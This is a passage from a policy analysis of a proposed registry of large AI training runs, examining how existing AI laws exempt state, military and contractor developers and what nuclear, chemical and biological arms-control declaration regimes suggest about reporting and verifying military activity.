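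However, the dispute also shows a government putting heavy pressure on a developer that refused its terms. In this case, the Pentagon had other suppliers. If one company moved far ahead of the rest, the Pentagon would find it harder to switch, and taking control of that company might look more attractive.

A government can also take partial control of a company without buying it. Officials could decide which models the company trains, who may use them and how its data centres are guarded, while private investors keep their shares. China could direct its private developers this way, and outsiders would have no purchase to notice.

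Data on chip ownership might not show that a government had taken over an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so if a government absorbed either company, Epoch AI would still list the chips under Microsoft, Amazon or another cloud provider. The company's training runs could disappear from a registry based on reporting by firms while the government-owned share of the world's computing power stayed the same.

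## What current AI rules require of government and military developers

Several governments already require AI developers to report some information, so drafters of a registry can borrow existing legal wording. Lawmakers wrote that wording mainly with technology companies in mind. As a result, whether a laboratory, a contractor or an army has to report can depend on a single noun, such as "company" or "system".

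### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing today to firm-based reporting across borders, because developers notify the European Commission directly and not through their own governments. The duty applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure or of learning that it will. The invented run of 3×10^26 FLOP is 30 times the EU figure. Its developer would know this from its plans, so the notice would normally be due well before training ended.

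The act's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and agencies. It covers anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. An openly run state laboratory (case A) that publishes a large model is therefore a provider, as is a state-owned company (case B) that sells one. A ministry that commissions a model and releases it under its own name would also be a provider.

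However, the duty depends on release, and an armed force that trains a model and keeps it (case D) has usually not placed it on the market. Under the act's preamble, some internal uses count as release, such as those that affect people's rights, so a welfare agency that used its own model to decide benefit claims might have to notify. An army's internal use could also affect people's rights, but the military exclusion would normally cover it.

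The EU AI Act has a separate exemption for research. According to the European Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, the act doesn't regulate research and development before the release of "an AI system or model". This exemption suits a law about products but not a registry meant to record training runs before they start. A state laboratory could train a model using far more than 10^25 FLOP and study it for years without having to notify the Commission, as long as it didn't release the model.

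Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the text that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces. The exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, it applies whether a public or a private body does the work, so a contractor can use it as well as a ministry.

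The exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while the duty to notify applies to models. In the act, a model is the trained core and a system is the product built around it, such as a chat assistant or a targeting program. If the contractor in case C supplies a general-purpose model to a defence ministry, which then builds a targeting program on it, the program is plainly exempt, but the model may not be.

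Read literally, the exclusion doesn't cover models. INNOQ's *Article 2* shows that the opening of the same article lists systems and general-purpose models separately, and that the research exemption names both, so the omission of models here seems deliberate. Schwab and colleagues also find that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU separates models from systems in binding law, which makes careless drafting a less likely explanation.

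But Article 2(3) also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whichever body they entrust with the work, and that sentence is not limited to AI systems. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It would also be odd to keep a targeting program secret while its maker documented the model inside it for EU officials. The literal reading, which exempts only systems, fits the words better, but the wider one would probably win in practice because a ministry can tell its contractor not to file.

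The boundary of "national security" is also unclear. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. A model that an intelligence agency shares with the police would fall under both. The analysis also argues that the exception conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice applied EU law to national rules that made telecoms companies hand data to intelligence agencies. By similar reasoning, a private contractor might remain subject to the AI Act even while working for an intelligence agency, and a future ruling could narrow the exception.

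Developers don't have to apply for the exclusion. A contractor or ministry that thinks it qualifies doesn't notify the Commission, which may never learn that the model exists. A court could review the claim, so the exclusion isn't formally self-judging, but someone outside the project would first have to know about the model.

The act's rules are also lenient for a ministry that buys a commercial model and post-trains it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The ministry in the earlier example used 10^24 FLOP to post-train a model that took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, or about 0.3%, so it would have nothing to notify even without a military exclusion.

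### The revoked US reporting order

For about 15 months, the United States had the beginnings of a national register of training runs. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report, each from a different set of people.

The first duty applied to "companies" developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. They had to report to the federal government their current and planned training, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set other limits, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

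The second duty required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" with a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order set the reporting threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak would match the 100,000 H100s assumed for the invented run, so the two duties covered machines and runs of roughly the same scale.

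The broader list of owners would have covered universities and research institutes that the first duty missed. It is doubtful whether "entities" also included federal agencies. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which defines a "person" to include state and local governments but doesn't mention the federal government. If agencies did count, El Capitan would still have been too slow to require reporting, but the planned 100,000-chip machine at Argonne would have exceeded the reporting threshold.

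American national laboratories complicate this further, because private organisations run most of them for the Energy Department. Limited liability companies manage Livermore and Oak Ridge, for example. A laboratory that looks like case A could therefore have been a "company" under the order. This matters most for biology, where the limit was lower, at 10^23 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about three days.

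The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their chips for a large training run. A foreign state laboratory that rented American chips, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did, might have appeared in such a report if its run was big enough. The report would have gone to the US government, not to an international body.

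In principle, this order raised few secrecy problems for a defence contractor, because the contractor was reporting to the government that had commissioned the work. The department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but never finished them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" and invites developers to let the government examine them. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order depends on companies' cooperation and expressly avoids any mandatory licence or clearance. A company can therefore volunteer its commercial model and leave out a classified one.

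### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the largest models. California's came first, in September 2025. On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed a revised law that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

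All three set their threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure assumed here for the registry, but none requires developers to report each run. Developers publish a report when they release a model, and they tell the state about serious accidents. The largest developers also publish safety plans and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York will keep a public list of large developers from 2027, but their filings will give owners and contact details, not the size or dates of any training run.

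The laws count post-training as part of the original run, including when a developer modifies an existing model, so a company's post-trained military version of its own frontier model would also be a frontier model. Under the EU's one-third test, a small amount of added training would make little difference.

Government developers mostly fall outside the New York and Illinois acts, because the duties apply to a "person". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines that term with a list of companies, individuals and "any other nongovernmental organization". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, uses almost the same words. A state-owned company (case B) is probably a person because the lists include companies, though its lawyers could argue that the word "other" limits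 the whole list to nongovernmental bodies.

California's law doesn't define "person," as AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows. American courts often presume that "person" excludes the government unless a statute indicates otherwise. Even a clearer definition couldn't bind the Pentagon, because states have no general power to regulate federal agencies.

The heavier duties also depend on revenue, applying to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. An army sells almost nothing, so it could train a very large model without meeting the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York separately exempts academic research at universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a publicly backed consortium that shares computing power among research institutions.

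A contractor working for the federal government is still a "person" under these laws, but it has narrower duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that all three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company could therefore omit the Pentagon's lawful use of its model from a risk assessment. It may also remove passages from its public documents to protect national security. The company decides this itself, but must explain why as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years.

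California's law goes further and does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The Pentagon and a developer can thus create an exemption through the terms of their contract, although a court could ask whether the conflict is real. Read literally, the clause wouldn't exempt a developer that works as a subcontractor for a defence firm, because its contract isn't with the government.

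An Illinois bill includes a procedure that a registry could copy. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes. This is a form of managed access to company documents, though the bill doesn't extend it to government sites.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which CSET translates as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, is one of only two laws in Schwab and colleagues' sample that require model developers across the whole economy to assess and manage risk. The other is the EU's. A decree sets the threshold for the Korean act's strictest safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, with some other conditions. The act's definition of an AI business operator includes government agencies that carry on AI-related business, so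 being public does not by itself exempt a state laboratory.

The act exempts AI used only for national defence or national security, and leaves the details to presidential decree. This is another exclusive-purpose test, but the executive, which also runs the armed forces, decides the details of what the exemption covers. APC (2025), an international network of digital-rights groups, lists the exemption and weak penalties among the act's controversial parts.

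China requires companies to file information about AI services but not about training runs. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. The national internet regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted. State-owned firms such as China Telecom must go through the same process as private firms to offer a public chatbot.

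China's generative AI rules don't apply to companies or research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. They also contain no FLOP threshold, so a small public chatbot may need a filing while a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP inside a laboratory or an army does not. China could base part of a state declaration on these filings, but it would first have to ask developers about unreleased models. The internet regulator can't command the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission.

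### Defence rules that researchers could not count

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including Britain, France, India, Israel and Japan. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 22% of the individual provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

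The study deliberately leaves out defence and national security. It cites the EU's exclusion as the clearest example of a defence exemption and reports that comparable exemptions recur across the sample. It also notes that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and that outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. The study therefore doesn't count defence exemptions. For the same reason, the absence of reporting rules from a country's published law doesn't prove that its army has none.

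The same uncertainty would affect a registry. France may or may not already require its armed forces to report large training runs to the defence minister. Another government might not be able to tell from French public law whether France could produce an accurate declaration.

In the civilian findings, public authorities carry 46% of the duties to assess large-scale risks from AI, but most of these duties require a ministry or regulator to monitor AI in general rather than assess the government's own systems. None of the duties applies specifically before a model's release, when a government would have to report its own training. A 2025 Brazilian resolution is a partial exception because it requires courts to assess the AI they adopt, but courts don't train frontier models.

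### Treaties, the UN panel and voluntary schemes

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on the subject. It applies to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, so in principle it covers state laboratories and contractors. But it excludes national defence and lets each member exempt activities that protect its national security interests. Even where the treaty applies, it doesn't require reports of training runs. Schwab and colleagues excluded it from their count because it deals with AI in general rather than the particular risks of general-purpose models.

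The treaty exempts a training run by an armed force because of its subject matter, but exempts a run by an intelligence agency only if the government decides that the work protects national security. This comes close to letting the government judge for itself whether it is exempt. Such work should still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the treaty gives nobody a right to inspect it.

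The United Nations General Assembly also excluded military matters when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts review published research and write reports, but they cannot demand data from anyone. A registry with the same mandate would omit case D entirely.

Voluntary schemes are open to state developers, and a few have joined. The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, including public bodies. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected and published developers' answers to a common questionnaire. About 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round. They describe how they find risks and how they test and protect their models, but they don't list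 their training runs.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. They included Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which shows that a state laboratory can accept the same commitments as a company, and G42, which has state investors. They did not include any armed force or intelligence agency, or the developers of the other state models described earlier, including China Telecom and the Swiss universities behind Apertus. Signatories agreed to give more detail to trusted bodies such as their home governments, and the Abu Dhabi institute's home government is also its owner.

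The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers only companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and press accounts mention no matching promise about models that federal agencies train. Much of the wording wouldn't fit an agency, because agencies have no board of directors.

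### Why a contractor may be unable to file abroad

Suppose an American company trains the model in case C on classified data, and a firm-based registry in Geneva asks for the company's name, the data centres, and the size, dates and purpose of the run. The Pentagon may have classified one or more of these facts, even though they are fairly harmless for a commercial developer to report.

American rules allow people to see classified information only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work, and the registry's staff would ordinarily meet neither condition. The federal manual for contractors with clearances also forbids them to publish even unclassified facts about a classified contract without approval. Leaving out a training run's purpose doesn't solve the problem, because several harmless facts may together reveal a secret one. If a company known for analysing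 satellite images reports a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP at a data centre beside an intelligence agency, a rival can guess that the company is training a model to analyse images for that agency.

Arms-export rules are another obstacle because they treat sending technical data about military equipment to a foreigner as an export, which usually needs a licence. A bare FLOP total probably isn't such data, but training code or test results might be. Other countries have similar restrictions. Britain's Official Secrets Act covers government contractors as well as officials, and China's secrecy law restricts sending state secrets abroad.

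The contractor therefore risks a fine from the registry's member states if it doesn't file, and prison or the loss of its clearance or contract if it does, so it will almost certainly not file. If even the contract's existence is classified, the contractor can't tell the registry that it is claiming an exemption, and the registry can't distinguish it from a company that trained nothing.

The Pentagon could approve a limited entry or write permission to file into the contract. Either would remove the conflict, but the government would then decide what the registry receives. For classified work, even a firm-based duty depends on the state, and unlike a state-based agreement, it doesn't oblige the state to send anything. Narrower exemptions could keep more of these runs on record, but someone with authority over the secrets would still have to release the facts.

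### The five cases under these rules

The table applies the main instruments to a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP and assumes that the developer operates where the law applies. "Report" means any duty to tell a public authority about the model. In the three American states and South Korea, this duty requires much less than a registry entry would.

| Case | EU AI Act | US order 14110 (revoked) | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea | China's filing rules |
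|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Openly run state laboratory | Report if it releases the model; research is exempt | No report of the run, unless a company manages the laboratory; may have to report the cluster | Mostly outside; unclear if a company manages the laboratory | Report if its work counts as AI business | File only for a service to the public |
| B. State-owned company | Report if it releases the model | Report | Probably report | Report | File only for a service to the public |
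| C. Private contractor, classified data | Probably exempt, though the wording covers "systems" and not models | Report to the US government | Report in principle; California yields to a conflicting federal contract | Exempt if the purpose is solely defence or security | No filing |
| D. Armed force or intelligence agency | Exempt | No report of the run; duty to report the cluster doubtful | Outside | Exempt if the purpose is solely defence or security | No filing |
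| E. Nationalised project | Report if it releases the model, except for purely military use | Report while a company does the training | Report while a company does the training; lawful federal activity doesn't count as a risk | Report if it counts as AI business, unless the purpose is solely defence or security | File only for a service to the public |

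## How weapons treaties treat military activity in declarations

Governments have filed declarations under weapons treaties for more than half a century, and the record shows how they respond when other countries ask about their armed forces. They have given rivals a day's notice of missile launches and have also hidden entire weapons programmes. The wording of the treaties explains some of this difference, but whether anyone else could notice an omission has mattered at least as much.

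### Fuel that leaves the nuclear inspection system

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards. The IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, covers nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control. Reporting is state-based. Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports from them to the IAEA, which checks the accounts with its own measurements.

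The word "peaceful" leaves a gap, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) traces the rule for these uses to Committee 22, in which governments negotiated the standard agreement. The committee worked from a note by the IAEA's Director General that already contained language on material in non-peaceful activities. The result was paragraph 14, under which a country can take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use in these steps:

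1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while it is outside safeguards.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
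4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It can't veto the military activity or ask for classified information about it. So the state doesn't have full control over the exemption, although it alone decides whether to build the submarine.

No country has yet completed such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* (2026). Australia told the IAEA in September 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines from Britain and the United States. Nearly five years later, Australia and the IAEA were still discussing how to define the sites and the areas for which Australia would keep accounts, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations,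 Vienna. Inspectors had by then visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples.

Brazil is building its own submarine under similar conditions, set by Article 13 of a separate agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it had decided to start talks. It submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022, and preliminary discussions began the next day. In September 2024 inspectors tested a procedure for checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor without exposing sensitive information, according to the IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024). A year later the Japanese diplomat Shimizu (2025) said in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that the talks had accelerated. But Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that it was still developing the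 procedures with the two agencies. South Korea became the third country in such talks when it held its first technical consultation in October 2026.

In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, Rauf (2026) calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards, some of it weapons-grade. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium enough for one nuclear weapon, so every 1,000 kilograms would be enough for 40. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna replies that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the arrangement will let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives.

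The programmes also differ a good deal in risk. Brazil and South Korea plan to use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. Australia's fuel will be weapons-grade, but it will arrive inside sealed reactors that need no refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse that promise.

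Governments also disagree about who should approve an arrangement. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that China wants the IAEA's board and all its member states to decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States says the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate. The Director General will send each finished arrangement to the board "for appropriate action", which doesn't settle whether the board must approve it. A registry with a similar exemption should work out its procedure before the first military case, because cooperative countries have spent about five years on this one.

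Paragraph 14 would suit a chip register quite well. An army might, for example, withdraw 100,000 registered H100s from inspection for 90 days. It would keep reporting the number and type of these chips, but not what they were computing. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips could perform about 3×10^26 useful operations in that time, so other governments would know the maximum size of a secret run on them.

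However, inspectors can measure returned uranium, while they can't tell by looking at a returned chip whether it spent three months training a model or translating messages. The army also keeps the trained model. Returning the chips to inspection therefore restores much less confidence than returning the fuel, and a registry would still need an entry for the training run.

### How undeclared nuclear work came to light

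North Korea's first nuclear declaration, in 1992, stated that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors pointed to several. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused on the grounds that they were military. The safeguards agreement has no exemption for military sites, because safeguards apply to nuclear material wherever it is. The IAEA's board rejected North Korea's argument, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

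Inspectors could challenge North Korea's declaration because it contained a number they could test. If the country had declared only "some plutonium", the samples would not have contradicted it. A registry entry that gives total FLOP allows a similar test against chip-hours.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear sites in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. South Korea carried out unreported uranium enrichment and plutonium experiments between 1982 and 2000, which Rauf cites as a reason for caution about its submarines. The government itself disclosed the enrichment work in 2004 while preparing its first declaration under an additional IAEA agreement that required broader reporting. A wider reporting duty can therefore reveal old omissions, particularly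 if officials have to ask their own laboratories what they have done.

Managed access to military sites has worked in some cases, but it can fail if access is delayed. In 2004 Brazil would not let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, which used navy technology. The two sides agreed to keep the machines partly hidden and let inspectors check the pipes and connections around them, since the inspectors needed to track the uranium but did not need to know how the centrifuges worked.

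In 2012, the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military base where it suspected past weapons-related experiments. It didn't get access until September 2015, and Iranian staff took the samples while the IAEA monitored them. By then satellite images had shown years of demolition and rebuilding, and the IAEA concluded that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. A government could destroy the records of a training run much more quickly than it could rebuild a site. Managed access to a military data centre would therefore need a deadline, and preferably records that the owner can't change.

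### What nuclear-armed states offer

The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises don't have to accept safeguards, but each has made a "voluntary offer" to place some civilian facilities under them. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, partly because West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons undertake to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, while members in general undertake only to cooperate in applying them. The preamble to the UK's current agreement keeps this distinction (UK government, 2018).

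A voluntary offer excludes weapons work from the start. Britain can also withdraw material from safeguards for national-security reasons, though it publishes notices when it does. The IAEA inspects only a few of the facilities on offer in the five states, since it has little reason to spend its budget looking for secret weapons production in countries that openly have nuclear weapons. Reports of American or Chinese training runs would be much more useful than these inspections, because a registry is meant to show what the leading developers are doing.

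The United States' Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, gives the IAEA more information and access than the voluntary offer does. However, the United States excludes any case in which applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places and information. It decides for itself when this exclusion applies, and it can use managed access at the sites it does declare. Because the exclusion covers information as well as sites, other countries can't count how often the government has used it.

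Before the first declaration, the president sent Congress a list of the sites he planned to declare. In 2009 the Government Printing Office accidentally put the 266-page document online. Officials said the damage was limited because agencies had already removed anything of direct national-security significance. A registry should plan for a similar leak. Governments will lose less from one if each entry contains only the training run's size, dates and rough location.

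### Operators that report directly in Europe

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) system is the closest precedent for firm-based reporting. Under the 1957 Euratom Treaty, companies that run nuclear plants send technical descriptions and accounts of their nuclear material directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors. The Commission can also punish companies, and in 1990 it put a German fuel maker under outside management for four months after the company sent uranium to the United States without declaring it.

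Article 84 first forbids the Commission from treating material differently according to its intended use. It then exempts material for defence while operators are "specially" processing it for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption therefore begins at a physical stage that an inspector can identify, and a government's intention to use civilian material in a weapon someday isn't enough.

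A registry could use the same idea for a ministry that buys a commercial model. The original training would need an entry even if the developer already had a military customer in mind, and only the post-training on classified data would be exempt. But the rule would also exempt the whole run when an intelligence agency trains a model on secret data from the start, since all of it would count as special processing.

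Careful wording doesn't always keep an exemption narrow. The European Commission wanted information about the waste from dismantling Jason, a small training reactor at the British navy's college in Greenwich. One part of the Euratom Treaty had a military exemption, but the part requiring this information did not. The EU's Court of Justice still ruled in 2005 that the treaty doesn't apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all. The ruling supports the wider reading of the AI Act's military exclusion, in which the exclusion covers AI models as well as AI systems.

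### Chemical protection work on the same forms as industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no general military exemption. It bans chemical weapons but allows armed forces to make small amounts of nerve agents and similar poisons to test gas masks, detectors and medicines. Governments declare this work to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Chemical companies report their activities to a national authority, which declares them to the OPCW, much as in the state-based registry described earlier.

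The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin and mustard gas and have very few peaceful uses. A country may never hold more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Production limits depend on where the chemicals are made and for what purpose.

| Where a country makes Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purpose | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
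| One small-scale facility | Protection, research, medicine | Within the national limit of one tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres | Yes |
| One other facility for protection | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medicine, but not protection | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

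The rules in this table are stricter for the military. A hospital laboratory that makes 50 grams doesn't need to declare it, but a defence laboratory must declare any amount. A training-run registry could likewise set a lower reporting threshold for government runs than for commercial ones. It could also require each state to do its secret runs at one or two named data centres. Inspectors would then know where to look, and a large military run anywhere else would be a violation even if nobody knew its purpose.

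States also send the OPCW yearly information about their national protection programmes. This information is much less detailed than the facility declarations, and inspectors don't check it. A government can therefore describe its research on protective suits in a few general lines, but it must account for the sarin it used to test them.

Eight countries have declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the convention, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. One of the eight, widely identified as South Korea, asked for secrecy, and OPCW documents called it only "a State Party". Inspectors knew what it had and watched the destruction, but the public never received official confirmation of which country it was. A registry could protect a government training run the same way, by giving inspectors a full entry and everyone else an anonymous one.

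Other countries filed incomplete declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW staff soon found gaps in its account. Samples from a military research centre contained traces linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX, although Syria had not declared any nerve agent work there. Syria amended its declaration many times but did not resolve the OPCW's questions. In Libya, the new government that followed Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 disclosed chemical shells that his government had not declared.

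Russia never declared the nerve agents known as Novichoks. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov described the secret programme publicly in 1992, and Russian authorities arrested him and put him on trial before dropping the case in 1994. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The Chemical Weapons Convention had always banned any poison made as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals for routine declaration didn't include Novichoks until members added them in 2019. A registry with a fixed FLOP threshold would similarly miss training runs that fall below it because a new method needs less computing.

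The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at short notice at any site in another member state, including a military base. Wasil and colleagues write that the host can't refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours. The host then has up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to let them into the site. It may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random, but it must try to show by other means that what it hides is lawful.

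A data centre's operator could easily delete a model within 108 hours, but could not remove 100,000 chips and their cooling system in that time without satellites detecting it. Managed access of this kind could therefore more easily confirm that a hidden data centre exists than what was trained there.

As far as the public record shows, no member has requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. They write that countries tend not to request such inspections when a suspected violator has a powerful ally. For AI, they propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. An army would have to agree to this in advance, but would then find it harder to treat the inspection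 as a hostile act.

### Biodefence and the voluntary form

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but allows defensive research. It has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year in reports called confidence-building measures, and they expanded the exchange in 1991. Filing the reports is a political commitment, not a legal duty.

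On the biodefence form, a country states whether it has a national programme and, if so, its aims, its funding and the share of the work done by contractors. For each main site, the country gives the location, the number of military and civilian staff, the floor area of its high-security laboratories, and its publications. The form also covers private contractors' sites that do a substantial amount of defence work. A country with nothing to declare can tick a box, so readers can distinguish it from a country that did not report.

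For more than three decades, fewer than half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed their annual declarations. In the early 2020s, roughly 100 of about 185 members filed each year. Some small countries probably don't file because they lack the staff. A completed form shows only what a government has chosen to include, and nobody has the right to check it.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and other medical products. By most accounts, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign officials who suspected a laboratory leak couldn't prove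 it.

Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting for its failure to catch this programme, which defectors exposed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had led a Biopreparat institute, reached Britain in 1989 and described its work. When British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, they knew what to ask partly because of him. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia admitted past offensive work in its form that year, although other governments considered the account incomplete.

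Biopreparat is a troubling precedent for a registry that covers only civilian developers. Its institutes were officially closer to the openly run laboratory in case A than to the armed force in case D. A registry that classified developers by official status would have requested an entry from such an institute, but a dishonest institute would have described a medical project.

The United States also left projects out of its declarations, although it regarded them as lawful defence. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three of them. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and produced harmless bacteria in it. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that might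 resist vaccines, because Russian scientists had reported one.

None of the three projects appeared in the annual American forms. Government lawyers had concluded that the projects were defensive, and officials considered them too sensitive to disclose. But to outsiders, a copy of a Soviet bomblet looks much the same whether its builder wants to defend against it or use it. Declaring the projects might have caused some suspicion, but the newspaper report caused more because it came less than two months after the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute that rejection to concern about companies' proprietary information.

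A military AI laboratory would face a similar problem if it trained a model to attack computer networks to test its own defences. Its lawyers might well be right that the run was defensive, but if the registry lets them leave it out for that reason, the entries will omit the runs most likely to alarm other countries. With a duty to report every run above a given size, whatever its purpose, the people running the project no longer decide whether to report it.

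### Missile launches announced in advance

Under some agreements, governments report only military events. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each side sends the date, the launch area and the planned impact area through a permanent communications centre. The notice is valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one.

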